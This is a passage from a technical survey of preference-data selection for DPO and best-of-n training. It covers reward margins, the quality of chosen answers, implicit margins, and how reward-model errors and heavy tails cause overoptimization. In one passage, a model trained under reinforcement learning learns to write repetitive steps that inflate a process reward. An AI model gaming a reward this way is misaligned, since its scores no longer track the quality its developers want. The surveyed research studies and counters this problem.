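| C | 0.2 | 55% | 0.1 | 0.48 |
| D | 0.2 | 55% | −3.0 | 0.95 |

Keeping the two pairs with the largest reward margins selects A and B, while keeping the two with the smallest implicit margins selects B and D, even though D's label is little better than chance. Advice to prefer "large margins" or "small margins" is therefore of little use unless it specifies which margin.

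### Where to take the rejected answer

A common recipe samples five answers to each prompt and pairs the highest-scoring one with the lowest-scoring one. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested this recipe on two Llama and two Mistral models, using prompts from the public collection UltraFeedback and scores from the reward model ArmoRM. They evaluated the trained models on AlpacaEval 2, in which an LLM judge compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of a reference model. The table shows length-controlled win rates, which correct for the judge's preference for long answers.

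| Pairs used for DPO | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 7.5 | 6.9 | 23.8 | 17.6 |
| Better and worse of two answers | 10.7 | 15.1 | 31.9 | 22.0 |
| Best and worst of five answers | 16.6 | 16.0 | 45.2 | 31.0 |

With only two answers, both go into the pair and the reward model only determines which is labeled chosen, so the second row is an equal-size random baseline. Selecting from five answers adds 13.4 points for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 9.0 for Mistral-7B-Instruct, but only 0.9 for the base Mistral model. The two larger gains far exceed those from pool filtering in the earlier sections, though an LLM judged the outputs.

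When Xiao and colleagues paired the best answer with the worst, drawing more samples eventually lowered the model's score, even though the best answer keeps improving with more samples. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 45.2 with five samples, 46.9 with 20, 43.0 with 60 and 42.0 with 400. The training loss fell as the number of samples grew, so the model was fitting the pairs more closely without giving better answers.

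To find out whether the highest- or lowest-scoring answers caused the problem, they sampled 200 answers to each prompt and picked seven: the lowest-scoring, the highest-scoring, and those closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. They then trained each of the four models on each of the 21 possible pairings, producing 84 models. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, pairing the answers closest to two standard deviations above and below the mean gave a win rate of 48.18 percent, compared with 45.23 percent for pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring of five answers.

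Suppose the scores for one prompt follow a normal distribution with mean 0.50 and standard deviation 0.10. With 400 samples, the highest score would be about 0.80 and the lowest about 0.20. The table combines these invented scores with the actual results from repeating the experiment with 400 samples, again on Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Rejected answer | Score in the example | Win rate, chosen at the maximum (0.80) | Win rate, chosen at +2 standard deviations (0.70) |
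|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.20 | 42.0 | 39.4 |
| −2 standard deviations | 0.30 | 49.1 | 50.7 |
| −1 standard deviation | 0.40 | 48.3 | 48.4 |
| Mean | 0.50 | 48.2 | 46.8 |
| +1 standard deviation | 0.60 | 42.3 | 35.2 |
| +2 standard deviations | 0.70 | 28.4 | not applicable |

Training on pairs with small reward margins gave poor results, as did training on pairs whose rejected answer had the lowest reward. Between these extremes, the rejected answer's exact reward mattered much less. When the chosen answer had the highest reward, moving the rejected one from two standard deviations below the mean to the mean lowered the win rate by 0.9 points. That is within the noise, since the standard error of a single win rate on 805 prompts can reach about 1.8 points.

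This also explains why a rule that takes less compute works. Xiao and colleagues suggest using the lowest-scoring of five random answers as the rejected one, to approximate an answer two standard deviations below the mean. For a normal distribution, the lowest of five is on average only 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, or at 0.38 in the example, but the results suggest that this is low enough. When they used this rule and took the chosen answer from a growing number of samples, all four models improved as that number rose from 5 to 200, apart from a slight drop for Llama-3-8B-Instruct after 100.

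They attribute the harm from extreme pairs to overfitting. They argue that the gap between the highest and lowest scores grows with the number of samples, until $\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$ is nearly flat and gives little to learn from. But that expression uses the reward model's scores, whereas the DPO loss uses the implicit margin, which starts at zero for every pair. The argument therefore holds only if the model quickly learns to separate answers with very different reward scores. The low training loss for such pairs supports this assumption. Another possible reason for the harm is that the model almost never writes answers like the worst of 400, so training against them does little for ordinary answers.

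The evidence for the three-point gain over the usual recipe is weaker than the evidence that extreme pairs do harm. Xiao and colleagues got 45.23 percent when they ran the usual recipe themselves, but they also list an earlier result by Meng and colleagues, who got 48.2 percent from DPO with five samples on the same starting model. Choosing the position carefully with 200 samples only equals that figure, using forty times as many sampled answers. Differences in training may explain the earlier result, but they don't affect the comparison between the minimum and two standard deviations below the mean, because Xiao and colleagues trained both models themselves from the same samples.

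Their experiment also keeps every prompt and changes only the answers. A cutoff on the reward margin affects which prompts remain, because some prompts produce more varied answers than others. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models* found a sharp fall when only the tenth of pairs with the widest margins remained. That fall could therefore come from extreme answers, unusual prompts or the smaller dataset.

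### The quality of the chosen answer

Widening the reward margin between the chosen and rejected answers usually raises the chosen answer's score as well. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that most of the benefit comes from the better chosen answer rather than the wider margin.

Part of their case is a coverage theorem. Let $y_h$ be an excellent answer that never appears in the distribution from which the pairs come. Then one step of gradient descent on the DPO loss leaves its probability unchanged:

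$$\pi_{\theta_{t+1}}(y_h \mid x) = \pi_{\theta_t}(y_h \mid x).$$

The loss depends only on the answers in the pairs, so it does not directly raise the probability of an answer that is missing from them. If $y_h$ appears, its probability rises when it wins more of its comparisons than the model's implicit margins predict, and falls when it wins fewer. For example, an answer that wins 70 percent of its comparisons loses probability if the model predicts 80 percent.

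The proof assumes that training can adjust each answer's probability ratio independently. In a real network, all answers share the same parameters, so training on one clear explanation makes other clear explanations more likely. Even without shared parameters, probabilities must add up to 1, so changing some affects the others. Suppose the chosen answer, the rejected answer and an answer missing from the data have probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and training doubles the relative weight of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one. The weights become 0.4, 0.15 and 0.5, and after rescaling them to add up to 1, the missing answer's probability falls to 0.476. The theorem is best read as a claim about the direct effect of training, since DPO can still reach an excellent answer outside the data, but only by generalising from other answers.

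Pan and colleagues also derive the distribution that minimises the DPO loss when chosen and rejected answers are independent draws from distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$:

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

If an answer is twice as common among the chosen answers as among the rejected ones, its relative weight doubles when $\beta$ is 1 but is multiplied by 1,024 when $\beta$ is 0.1. Ordinary training stops long before reaching such an extreme solution.

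The formula treats chosen and rejected answers symmetrically, since doubling $\pi_w$ has the same effect as halving $\pi_l$. The argument for an asymmetry depends on where the two distributions usually differ. Replacing poor rejected answers with even worse ones mostly changes $\pi_l$ among answers that are almost never chosen, where the ratio $\pi_w/\pi_l$ is close to zero either way.

Pan and colleagues started from Tülu 3's 8-billion-parameter model after supervised fine-tuning. For each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts, they used five answers of different quality, as scored by a 27-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. They averaged every benchmark result over three training runs. Training with the best answer as the chosen one and the worst as the rejected one gave an AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 36.5%. The win rate fell to 33.6% when the second-best answer was the rejected one instead,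 and to 25.8% when the second-worst answer was the chosen one instead.

Changing the chosen answer also changes the margin, so the researchers built six more datasets to separate the two effects. This reward model's scores are often negative, and a negative score nearer to zero is better.

| Mean score of chosen answers | Mean reward margin | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0 |
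| −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6 |
| −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2 |
| −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4 |
| −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3 |
| −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3 |

The win rate depended mostly on the reward of the chosen answer (first column) and hardly on the margin (second column). With the same chosen answers, a wider margin added 1.4 and 0.8 points. With nearly equal margins, better chosen answers added 8.7 and 7.1 points. Each extra point of reward for the chosen answer raised the win rate by 2.3 to 4.0 points, compared with 0.3 to 0.9 for each extra point of margin.

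The candidate answers came from several language models, so the higher-scoring answers may also have come from stronger or more suitable models, and part of the effect could come from learning to imitate those models. Scores on the other benchmarks changed less. Between the top and bottom rows, accuracy on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K fell from 81.2 to 78.0 percent. On a smaller dataset, Open Assistant 2, every version of DPO lowered the score on IFEval, the benchmark of checkable instructions. The score fell from 74.3 to 72.3 when the best answer was paired with the worst, and to 66.5 when the second-worst answer was the chosen one.

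These results are consistent with those of Xiao and colleagues, although the two papers make different recommendations. Pan and colleagues' experiment used five answers, so it would not reveal the harm from rejecting the lowest-scoring of several hundred. Apart from such outliers, both papers found that the choice of rejected answer has little effect as long as it is clearly worse than the chosen one.

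In one setting the rejected answer hardly matters at all. Suppose the chosen answers are fixed in advance and the model being trained writes the rejected ones as it goes along. For small $\beta$, the weight $\sigma(-h)$ stays near one half, and the average push away from the rejected answers is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \sum_y \nabla \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla 1 = 0.$$

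To a first approximation, this form of DPO reduces to supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers. Most of the rest is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Pan and colleagues found that its win rate was 37.6 on UltraFeedback, against 35.8 for plain fine-tuning on the same chosen answers, and 19.0 against 18.7 on Open Assistant 2. A developer who works this way is close to doing rejection-sampling fine-tuning, and should focus on selecting the chosen answers.

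### Small implicit margins and fast convergence

In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) recommend training on the pairs with the smallest implicit margins. Their reason is that the weight $\sigma(-h)$ is small when the model already separates two answers by a wide margin, so training on that pair changes the model little.

They computed the margins with an existing Llama 3 model trained with DPO and the version from before that training. Scoring a pair takes four forward passes, since each model processes both answers. They then used the 10% of each dataset with the smallest margins to train a different model, the Tülu 3 model that Pan and colleagues used. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The last column shows results for SDPO, an earlier method that prioritizes pairs that have large implicit margins and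 on which reward models are confident.

| Dataset | Pairs in full | All pairs | Random tenth | Smallest implicit margins | SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 385,000 | 17.8 | 16.6 | 17.9 | 16.6 |
| Skywork | 77,000 | 18.1 | 19.6 | 20.6 | 17.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 61,000 | 18.4 | 17.5 | 18.4 | 16.7 |
| RLHFlow | 100,000 | 18.7 | 18.6 | 19.9 | 18.1 |

The selected tenth beat the random tenth on all four datasets, by 0.9 to 1.3 points. Each difference is within the benchmark's sampling error, but their agreement is some evidence that selection helps. The selected tenth also beat the full Skywork dataset, which is weaker evidence because a random tenth did too. Selecting and training took 83 minutes on Skywork, compared with 126 minutes for training on everything, but the 83 minutes exclude the time spent producing the models that computed the margins.

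The theory doesn't quite match the method. At the start of training, the Tülu model's own implicit margin is zero for every pair, so every pair has the same weight. The margins from the Llama models can help only if pairs that are hard for one model tend to be hard for another. Qi and colleagues give some support for this, since selecting pairs with three model families produced reward models of similar accuracy, between 74.9 and 75.9 percent.

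Their rule also sorts by signed value, so it keeps pairs with negative margins first. In these pairs, such as D in the first table, the scoring model gives the rejected answer the higher reward. Some are valuable corrections and others are mislabeled. Qi and colleagues call such inversions undesirable, but their rule has no lower limit that would remove them.

One of their results suggests that pairs with the lowest margins do harm training. They also trained reward models on the selected pairs and tested them on the benchmark RewardBench. Accuracy was 62.8 percent after training on the 5 percent of SHP with the lowest margins, 70.6 percent with the lowest 10 percent, and 71.1 percent with the lowest 15 percent. Too little data is unlikely to be the cause, since 5 percent of SHP is about 19,000 pairs, and about 7,700 pairs from Skywork were enough to reach 75.9 percent. Wrong labels would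 explain the drop if they were concentrated among the lowest-margin pairs, but nobody checked the labels.

Su, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Reveal the Mystery of DPO*, reach what looks like the opposite recommendation. They argue that DPO converges faster on pairs for which both the reward margin and the implicit margin are large. Their theorem bounds the size of the gradient after a given number of steps, and the part of the bound that depends on data selection is the factor

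$$1 + \mu \gamma c_0.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the largest share of pairs with two large margins at any prompt, $\mu$ is how many times as often the developer draws such pairs as uniform sampling would, and $c_0$ is a negative constant between −1 and −0.75. If $\gamma$ is 0.4 and $c_0$ is −0.8, the factor is 0.68 under uniform sampling. Drawing these pairs twice as often lowers it to 0.36, which tightens the bound.

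However, Su and colleagues restrict $\mu$ to values below 1, which would mean drawing the large-margin pairs less often than uniform sampling does. The bound would then be looser (at $\mu = 0.5$ the factor is 0.84). Their conclusion requires $\mu$ above 1. The rule also can't apply at the very start of training, when no pair has a large implicit margin.

The two recommendations are compatible because both follow from the loss being nearly flat when the implicit margin $h$ is large and positive. The loss's curvature with respect to $h$ is $\sigma(h)\sigma(-h)$, which falls from 0.25 at $h = 0$ to 0.045 at $h = 3$. Su and colleagues conclude from this that training soon settles, and Qi and colleagues conclude that the model has little left to learn. A model can converge quickly because its data are easy, and the theorem gives no information about how good its answers will be.

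The findings on reward margins also conflict less than they appear to. Qi and colleagues select pairs with small implicit margins, and such a pair can still have a large reward margin, as pair B does. Pairs like this have reliable labels and contain something the model has yet to learn. A selection method could find them by first setting a minimum reward margin to remove doubtful labels, then preferring small implicit margins among the rest. Neither paper tested this combination.

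### Judging a prompt or a chosen answer

Rejecting Instruction Preferences (RIP) judges a prompt by the reward scores of its chosen and rejected answers. Vague or confusing prompts tend to produce answers of very uneven quality, some of them poor, so RIP drops a prompt if its rejected answer scores too low or too far below the chosen one.

In the table of twenty scores from the first section, this method and selecting wide margins keep different prompts. Suppose the developer pairs the best and worst answers to each prompt. Keeping only prompts whose rejected answer scores at least 0.3 and whose margin is at most 0.5 leaves prompts 2 and 5. Requiring a margin of at least 0.5 instead leaves the other three.

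Pan and colleagues found that the rejected answer matters little, but they kept the prompts fixed, whereas RIP uses the rejected answer's score to decide which prompts to keep, so their finding does not count against this filter. In the example, prompt 5 has the weakest chosen answer in the table, at 0.6, and its margin is narrow only because none of its answers is good. A filter like this could therefore favour prompts on which all the model's answers are mediocre, unless it also requires a minimum score for the chosen answer. The filter also compares the rejected answers' scores across prompts, so it has the same problem with arbitrary offsets as pool filtering.

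Filtered DPO (Morimura et al., 2024) checks the chosen answer instead. The current model answers the same prompt, and the reward model scores both answers. If the chosen answer scores lower, the developer drops the pair. Suppose the chosen answer scores 0.7, the rejected answer 0.3, and the model's own answer 0.8. The margin of 0.4 may be reliable, but training on the pair would still raise the probability of an answer worse than the one the model already writes.

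The filter suits old preference datasets, whose chosen answers may come from weaker models. As the model improves, more pairs fail the filter, so a developer needs to reapply it during training. Pan and colleagues cite this work as part of the evidence that selecting high-quality examples improves DPO. Their own results explain why it should, since they found that a poor chosen answer limits what the model can learn.

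The filter compares answers to the same prompt, so reward offsets between prompts don't affect it. But a single sampled answer is a noisy standard. If the chosen answer is better than 80 percent of what the model writes, a fresh sample will still beat it one time in five, and the filter will then drop a useful pair. Comparing the chosen answer with the median of several samples would reduce these mistakes but require more sampling.

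A dataset can supply good answers that the model would rarely produce, and removing every answer the model didn't write would discard them. Pan and colleagues added answers from the model itself to UltraFeedback pairs. When the chosen answers were good, a 10 percent share of the model's own answers raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 34.5 to 39.4, and a 20 percent share raised it to 39.2. When the chosen answers were poor, a 10 percent share raised the win rate only from 25.8 to 27.7, which did not make up for the weak chosen answers. With good chosen answers, adding the model's own answers also lowered the score on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, from 58.6 to 56.7.

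### Using one margin on several datasets

A minimum margin of 0.5 is strict when scores run from 0 to 1, as in the table from the first section. With the reward model that Pan and colleagues used, the smallest mean margin across their six datasets was 1.34, so the same cutoff might remove very little. Two datasets can need different cutoffs even with the same reward model. If one contains five answers from a single model and the other contains answers from both strong and weak models, the second will have wider margins whether or not its labels are more reliable.

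Measuring margins in standard deviations, as Xiao and colleagues do, avoids fixing a number in advance. Their rule for choosing the two answers also improved Llama-3-8B-Instruct when they replaced ArmoRM with a Skywork reward model, until the gains levelled off. But dividing by each prompt's standard deviation discards information about label quality. A gap of four standard deviations is 0.80 points for a prompt with a standard deviation of 0.20, but 0.04 points for one with a standard deviation of 0.01. The developer would treat the two pairs alike, although the second gap may be smaller than the reward model's usual error. A minimum margin in raw points, set separately for each reward model and dataset, would exclude pairs like the second.

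Public preference datasets also need a check before any selection, because their labels are produced in different ways. SHP records human preferences, whereas UltraFeedback's labels come from automatic scores for several models' answers. A developer can score both answers in every pair with one reward model and look at the pairs with a negative margin, where the rejected answer scores higher than the preferred one. Either the score or the label may be wrong in these pairs. If they are common in one dataset or subject, that is a reason to read a sample before dropping or reversing them.

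Pan and colleagues removed repeated prompts and those already used in the supervised fine-tuning of their starting model. Their best pairs from UltraFeedback produced a win rate of 36.5, compared with 20.9 for the best pairs from Open Assistant 2. UltraFeedback had nine times as many prompts, so the difference does not show that its answers are better. A fair comparison of two datasets, or of two filters, needs equal numbers of pairs.

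A selection rule can also change the mix of subjects within a dataset. Qi and colleagues trained reward models on the pairs with the smallest implicit margins. On all four datasets, these models had higher overall accuracy than models trained on a random tenth of the pairs, but on three they were less accurate on reasoning questions. On RLHFlow, reasoning accuracy was 69.9 percent, compared with 75.6 percent for the random tenth and 77.2 percent for the full dataset. Setting a separate cutoff for each subject would keep the original mix, but the rule could still select the wrong reasoning pairs.

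## How errors in the reward score enter the training set

An answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Selection by score favours both kinds, so overrated answers enter the training set along with good ones. The damage depends on how the reward model's errors are distributed and on how strictly the developer filters.

### A score made of quality and error

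Write the score of an answer as

$$S = Q + E,$$

where $Q$ is the quality the developer wants and $E$ is the reward model's error. The score is a proxy reward, a measurable number that stands in for quality. If score and quality are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$, raising the mean score by $\Delta$ standard deviations raises mean quality by $\rho\Delta$ standard deviations. Keeping the top 10 percent of a pool, which raises the mean score by 1.75, therefore raises quality by only about 0.88 if the correlation is 0.5.

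The rest of the rise in score is error. Suppose quality has a variance of 1, and error has a variance of 3 and is independent of quality. The score then has a standard deviation of 2 points and a correlation of 0.5 with quality. The kept answers score 3.5 points above average, and 0.88 of those points come from quality and 2.62 from error. A developer who judged the filter by the scores of the kept answers would expect four times the real improvement.

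A better reward model can let the developer keep much more data for the same gain in quality. With a correlation of 0.6, the same 10 percent cutoff raises quality by 1.05. With a correlation of 0.5, the developer would have to keep only the top 4.5 percent to get that gain.

If the errors are normally distributed and independent of quality, stricter selection always raises quality, even when most of the rise in score is error. Over-selection, where stricter selection stops raising quality or lowers it, can happen only if at least one of those conditions fails.

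### Heavy tails and uneven errors

A distribution has a heavy tail if very large values, though rare, are far more common than under a normal or exponential distribution. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that errors of this kind can undo selection completely. Their theorem covers keeping every answer that scores above a cutoff $t$, as a pool filter does. Quality and error must be independent, quality must have a finite mean, and the error's tail must be both regular enough and sufficiently heavier than that of quality. Then

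$$\mathbb{E}[Q \mid Q + E \geq t] \to \mathbb{E}[Q] \quad \text{as } t \to \infty.$$

With a high enough cutoff, the kept answers are no better on average than random ones.

This happens because, when errors are heavy-tailed, ordinary differences in quality barely change the chance of passing a high cutoff. Suppose the chance of an error larger than $x$ is proportional to $1/x^2$, and the cutoff is 50. An answer of quality 2 passes if its error is at least 48, and one of quality −2 passes if its error is at least 52, so the better answer is only 1.17 times as likely to pass. With the normal errors of the earlier example and a cutoff of 5, it would be more than 1,500 times as likely.

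The gain can disappear suddenly as the filter gets stricter. Suppose, as a simpler case, that a reward model scores quality perfectly, except that one answer in a thousand contains an odd feature that adds 10 points. Keeping the top 10 percent raises quality by 1.74 standard deviations, and keeping the top 1 percent raises it by 2.43. But the top 0.1 percent consists almost entirely of the odd answers, so the gain is close to zero. The odd feature would rarely affect best-of-16 selection, because only 1.6 percent of prompts would have an odd answer among their 16 samples.

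By contrast, Kwa and colleagues prove that mean quality grows without limit as the cutoff rises if the error has thin enough tails and is still independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit. Normally distributed errors have thin enough tails.

They then looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model were approximately normal. Its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. A search for strings that exploit the larger model found some with raised scores, but the chat model would almost never write them. If it produced the best of these strings 1 percent of the time, its KL divergence from its normal behaviour would be 13.35 nats, and its mean reward would rise by less than 0.03.

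This suggests that the errors also have thin tails, although the experiment measured scores, not errors. A pool gathered from many sources may contain stranger text than a single chat model produces, so developers should still read some of the highest-scoring examples before training on them.

Even thin-tailed errors can make quality fall if they are larger for some answers than for others. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality follows a standard normal distribution. The reward model scores answers with quality between −1 and 1 with a random error that has a standard deviation of 2, and it scores all other answers exactly. Its scores are therefore right on average at every level of quality. Working through the example for three cutoffs gives the following results.

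| Cutoff | Share of answers kept | Mean quality of kept answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 0.74 |
| 2 | 14% | 0.57 |
| 4 | 1.8% | 0.32 |

Only the middling answers can score far above their true quality, so they make up most of the answers selected at a high cutoff. As the cutoff rises further, mean quality tends to 1, not to 0 as Kwa and colleagues say, because the better middling answers still pass more often than the worse ones. They are still right that selection can't raise mean quality without limit, which it could do if the errors were independent of quality.

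### How many samples before quality falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured over-selection directly in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Asking people to rate every selected answer would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller proxy reward models on the gold model's labels for pairs of answers, then selected answers with a proxy and scored them with the gold model. Because this design treats the gold score as true quality, the researchers could measure the proxy's error exactly.

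For best-of-n selection, they fitted the gain in gold score with

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is how quickly quality improves at first, and $\beta$ is how strongly over-selection counteracts that improvement. The gain peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$. With illustrative values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the peak is at $d = 2$, a KL divergence of 4 nats, which corresponds to about 147 answers per prompt under the usual best-of-n formula.

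| Answers per prompt | KL divergence, in nats | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.99 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 0.81 |

The simplest remedy is to limit $n$. In this example, a limit of 16 answers loses little, since it already gives 90 percent of the possible gain. But the right limit is hard to choose because it depends on $\beta$, which varies with the reward model. If $\beta$ were 0.5, the gain would peak at 0.50 with about six answers and fall to 0.19 with 64. A developer can find the right range by having people compare the answers selected at a few values of $n$.

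Independent normal errors would not produce this peak. Kwa and colleagues think the gold score falls because errors depend on quality, since answers that exploit a proxy may contain features that score badly on the true measure. They also say that OpenAI's reward models, which Gao and colleagues used, might have had heavier tails than the open ones. Neither explanation has been tested directly. The gold model is also only a substitute for human judgment. A proxy trained on its labels can inherit its faults, and those faults would count as quality in the experiment.

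### Lowering the scores of overrated answers

A developer can also try to correct the reward model itself before selecting. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, propose a method called PET. It samples several answers to a prompt, finds the one that the reward model scores highest, and adjusts the reward model to lower that score relative to a reference answer's. The reward model must still predict the preferences that people recorded. Training minimises

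$$\big(\text{mean score of best-of-}n\text{ answers} - \text{mean score of reference answers}\big) + \beta\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}$ is the usual loss on preference pairs and $\beta$ is a constant that sets its weight. Lowering a deserved high score would increase that loss, so in principle a high score survives only if the preference data support it.

In the main test, a language model with 1 billion parameters summarised Reddit posts. An LLM judge compared each best-of-n summary with one written by a person, and the table gives the percentage of comparisons that the model won.

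| Reward model | n = 16 | n = 32 | n = 64 | n = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 28.4 | 32.0 | 32.0 | 34.2 |
| PET | 38.2 | 36.6 | 39.2 | 36.8 |

The ordinary reward model's win rate rose by 5.8 points as $n$ grew, so the experiment shows no over-selection up to 128 samples. PET's advantage was already 9.8 points at 16 samples, which suggests that PET made the ranking more accurate at ordinary levels of selection. PET's results show no clear trend with $n$, and the differences between them may be noise.

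PET mattered much more under reinforcement learning than in best-of-n selection. When Xu and colleagues ran PPO without a KL penalty, the model trained on the ordinary reward won 7.2 percent of comparisons, while the one trained on PET's reward won 40.8 percent. With a KL penalty, the model trained on the ordinary reward won 40.2 percent. Selecting from existing answers is more like best-of-n than like PPO without a KL penalty, so a developer who does this should expect a benefit closer to the smaller one seen in best-of-n. This is an inference, because the experiments tested best-of-n answers and PPO models, not models fine-tuned on the selected answers.

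Pessimism can also penalise good answers. The theoretical guarantee for PET compares it only with best-of-n policies that the preference data cover, and it assumes that the reward model can represent the true reward. An excellent answer unlike anything in the preference data may lose its high score because no comparison supports it, so a filter based on PET could favour answers similar to those in the data.

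Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, describe a related remedy, which subtracts a penalty for uncertainty:

$$\hat{r}(x,y) - \lambda\, s(x,y).$$

Here $s$ measures how uncertain the score is, for instance how much the scores from several reward models differ, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\lambda$ at 1, an answer that scores 0.9 with an uncertainty of 0.3 ranks below one that scores 0.8 with an uncertainty of 0.05. But if all the reward models score long answers too high by the same amount, the error doesn't make their scores differ, so the penalty doesn't correct it.

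### What reward models overvalue

Some errors follow a pattern that a model can learn. Liu, Shi and Sun list kinds of answers that score well but that people judge poorly, including repetitive, overly verbose and stylistically exaggerated ones. Confidence or agreement with the user can also raise a score if annotators rewarded it.

A reward model can also give too little weight to what the user asked for. One part of *RewardBench 2* adds a precise instruction to each prompt, such as to answer without the letter u. Only one of the four answers complies, so guessing would pick it 25 percent of the time. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the best reward model overall, gave the compliant answer the highest score 66.3 percent of the time. QRM-Gemma-2-27B, which also ranked near the top, did so 37.2 percent of the time. On another part of the benchmark, where the wrong answers stray from the question,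 the two models scored 98.4 and 95.4 percent. If a developer used QRM-Gemma-2-27B for best-of-4 selection on prompts with such precise instructions, more than 60 percent of the kept answers would break an explicit instruction.

Another part of the benchmark uses questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well on this part if it scores every correct answer above every incorrect one without strongly preferring one correct answer to another. An arbitrary preference for "red" over "green" does no harm when a developer judges answers one at a time. But best-of-n selection would keep "red" for almost every prompt of this kind, so the fine-tuned model's answers would become less varied without getting better.

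Ye and colleagues tried to improve a verifier by adding a process reward model's score to it. In reinforcement learning with the combined reward, answers grew steadily longer, and the model learned to write repetitive steps. The process score was the average over an answer's steps, so padding can raise it. For example, if three steps score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the average is 0.70. Adding six safe restatements that score 0.95 each raises it to 0.87, although the weak step remains.

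Ye and colleagues got better results when they used the same process score only to choose training examples. They sampled extra answers and kept the correct ones with the highest scores, as in the filter described earlier. For the incorrect answers, they tried selecting at random and keeping those with the lowest scores. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks after training with GRPO.

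| Starting model | Verifier only | Process score added to the reward | Process score filters correct answers | Process score filters both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2 | 35.3 | 40.2 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9 | 47.3 | 50.6 | 51.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 23.6 | 15.7 | 25.4 | 22.7 |

Adding the score lowered accuracy for all three models, while filtering the correct answers raised it. Filtering both correct and incorrect answers slightly lowered the Llama model's accuracy, perhaps because the process reward model came from the Qwen family and was less reliable on Llama's answers. For the Qwen models, randomly filtering both groups was only slightly better than no filtering, so most of their gain came from the process scores.

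The filter also helped RAFT++, the reweighted form of rejection-sampling fine-tuning. RAFT++ averaged 35.27 with four samples per prompt and 37.75 with eight. Sampling eight and using the process score to keep four gave 39.29. This is direct evidence that an imperfect learned score can improve training data when a verifier has already removed wrong answers. The score only has to be good enough to rank the answers that remain, even if it would be unsafe to maximise. The researchers still had to penalise answers with only one step or too many steps, to protect the filter from a known weakness.

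Correcting a reward model for length makes filtering select more strongly for the model's other errors. In the earlier example, the error has a variance of 3. Suppose 2 of this comes from an unjustified preference for length and 1 from a preference for a confident tone. The table shows how the top 10 percent changes if a correction removes all of the length error.

| Reward score | Rise in quality | Rise in length error | Rise in tone error |
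|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.88 | 1.75 | 0.88 |
| Corrected for length | 1.24 | 0 | 1.24 |

Correcting for length is worthwhile because selection then raises quality by 41 percent more than before. But it also raises the tone error by 41 percent more, because differences in tone now decide more of the close cases. A developer who checked only the length of the selected answers would miss this. Real corrections are also less precise. Longer answers are sometimes better, so a correction that removes all credit for length can remove some quality too. Shen found that models trained on the longest examples did better even on benchmarks with known answers.

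### From better ranking to better training

Gao's curve for best-of-n describes the selected answers. A model fine-tuned on those answers writes new ones, usually to new prompts, and can only reproduce patterns it learned from the training set. The reward model's errors therefore affect the new answers differently from the selected ones.

Two reward models can make different kinds of errors even if both scores have a correlation of 0.5 with quality. Suppose the first model's errors are pure noise, different for every answer, and the second model's errors all come from overrating length. Under the normal model, best-of-n selection gives the same quality with either one. The first model's noise only weakens the selection, because nothing in the text of an answer predicts the errors and the fine-tuned model can't learn them. With the second model, the fine-tuned model will learn to write longer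 answers, because length is visible in the text. A good best-of-n result therefore shows that a score can pick better examples, but not which habits the fine-tuned model will learn from them.

*RewardBench 2* tested 113 reward models on best-of-16 selection across seven benchmarks, using answers from the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model after supervised fine-tuning. The reward models' accuracy on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with their average result on the seven benchmarks. The correlation was strongest for factual accuracy and weaker for some tasks, such as following precise instructions.

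Accuracy was a much poorer guide for training with PPO, where higher accuracy brought little improvement beyond a moderate level. The same Tülu model averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks before this training. The experiment used 17 reward models, and the poor ones gave poor results. But among those that suited the Tülu model, reward models with accuracies anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 percent all produced models about as good as Tülu 3's DPO model, which averaged 60.3.

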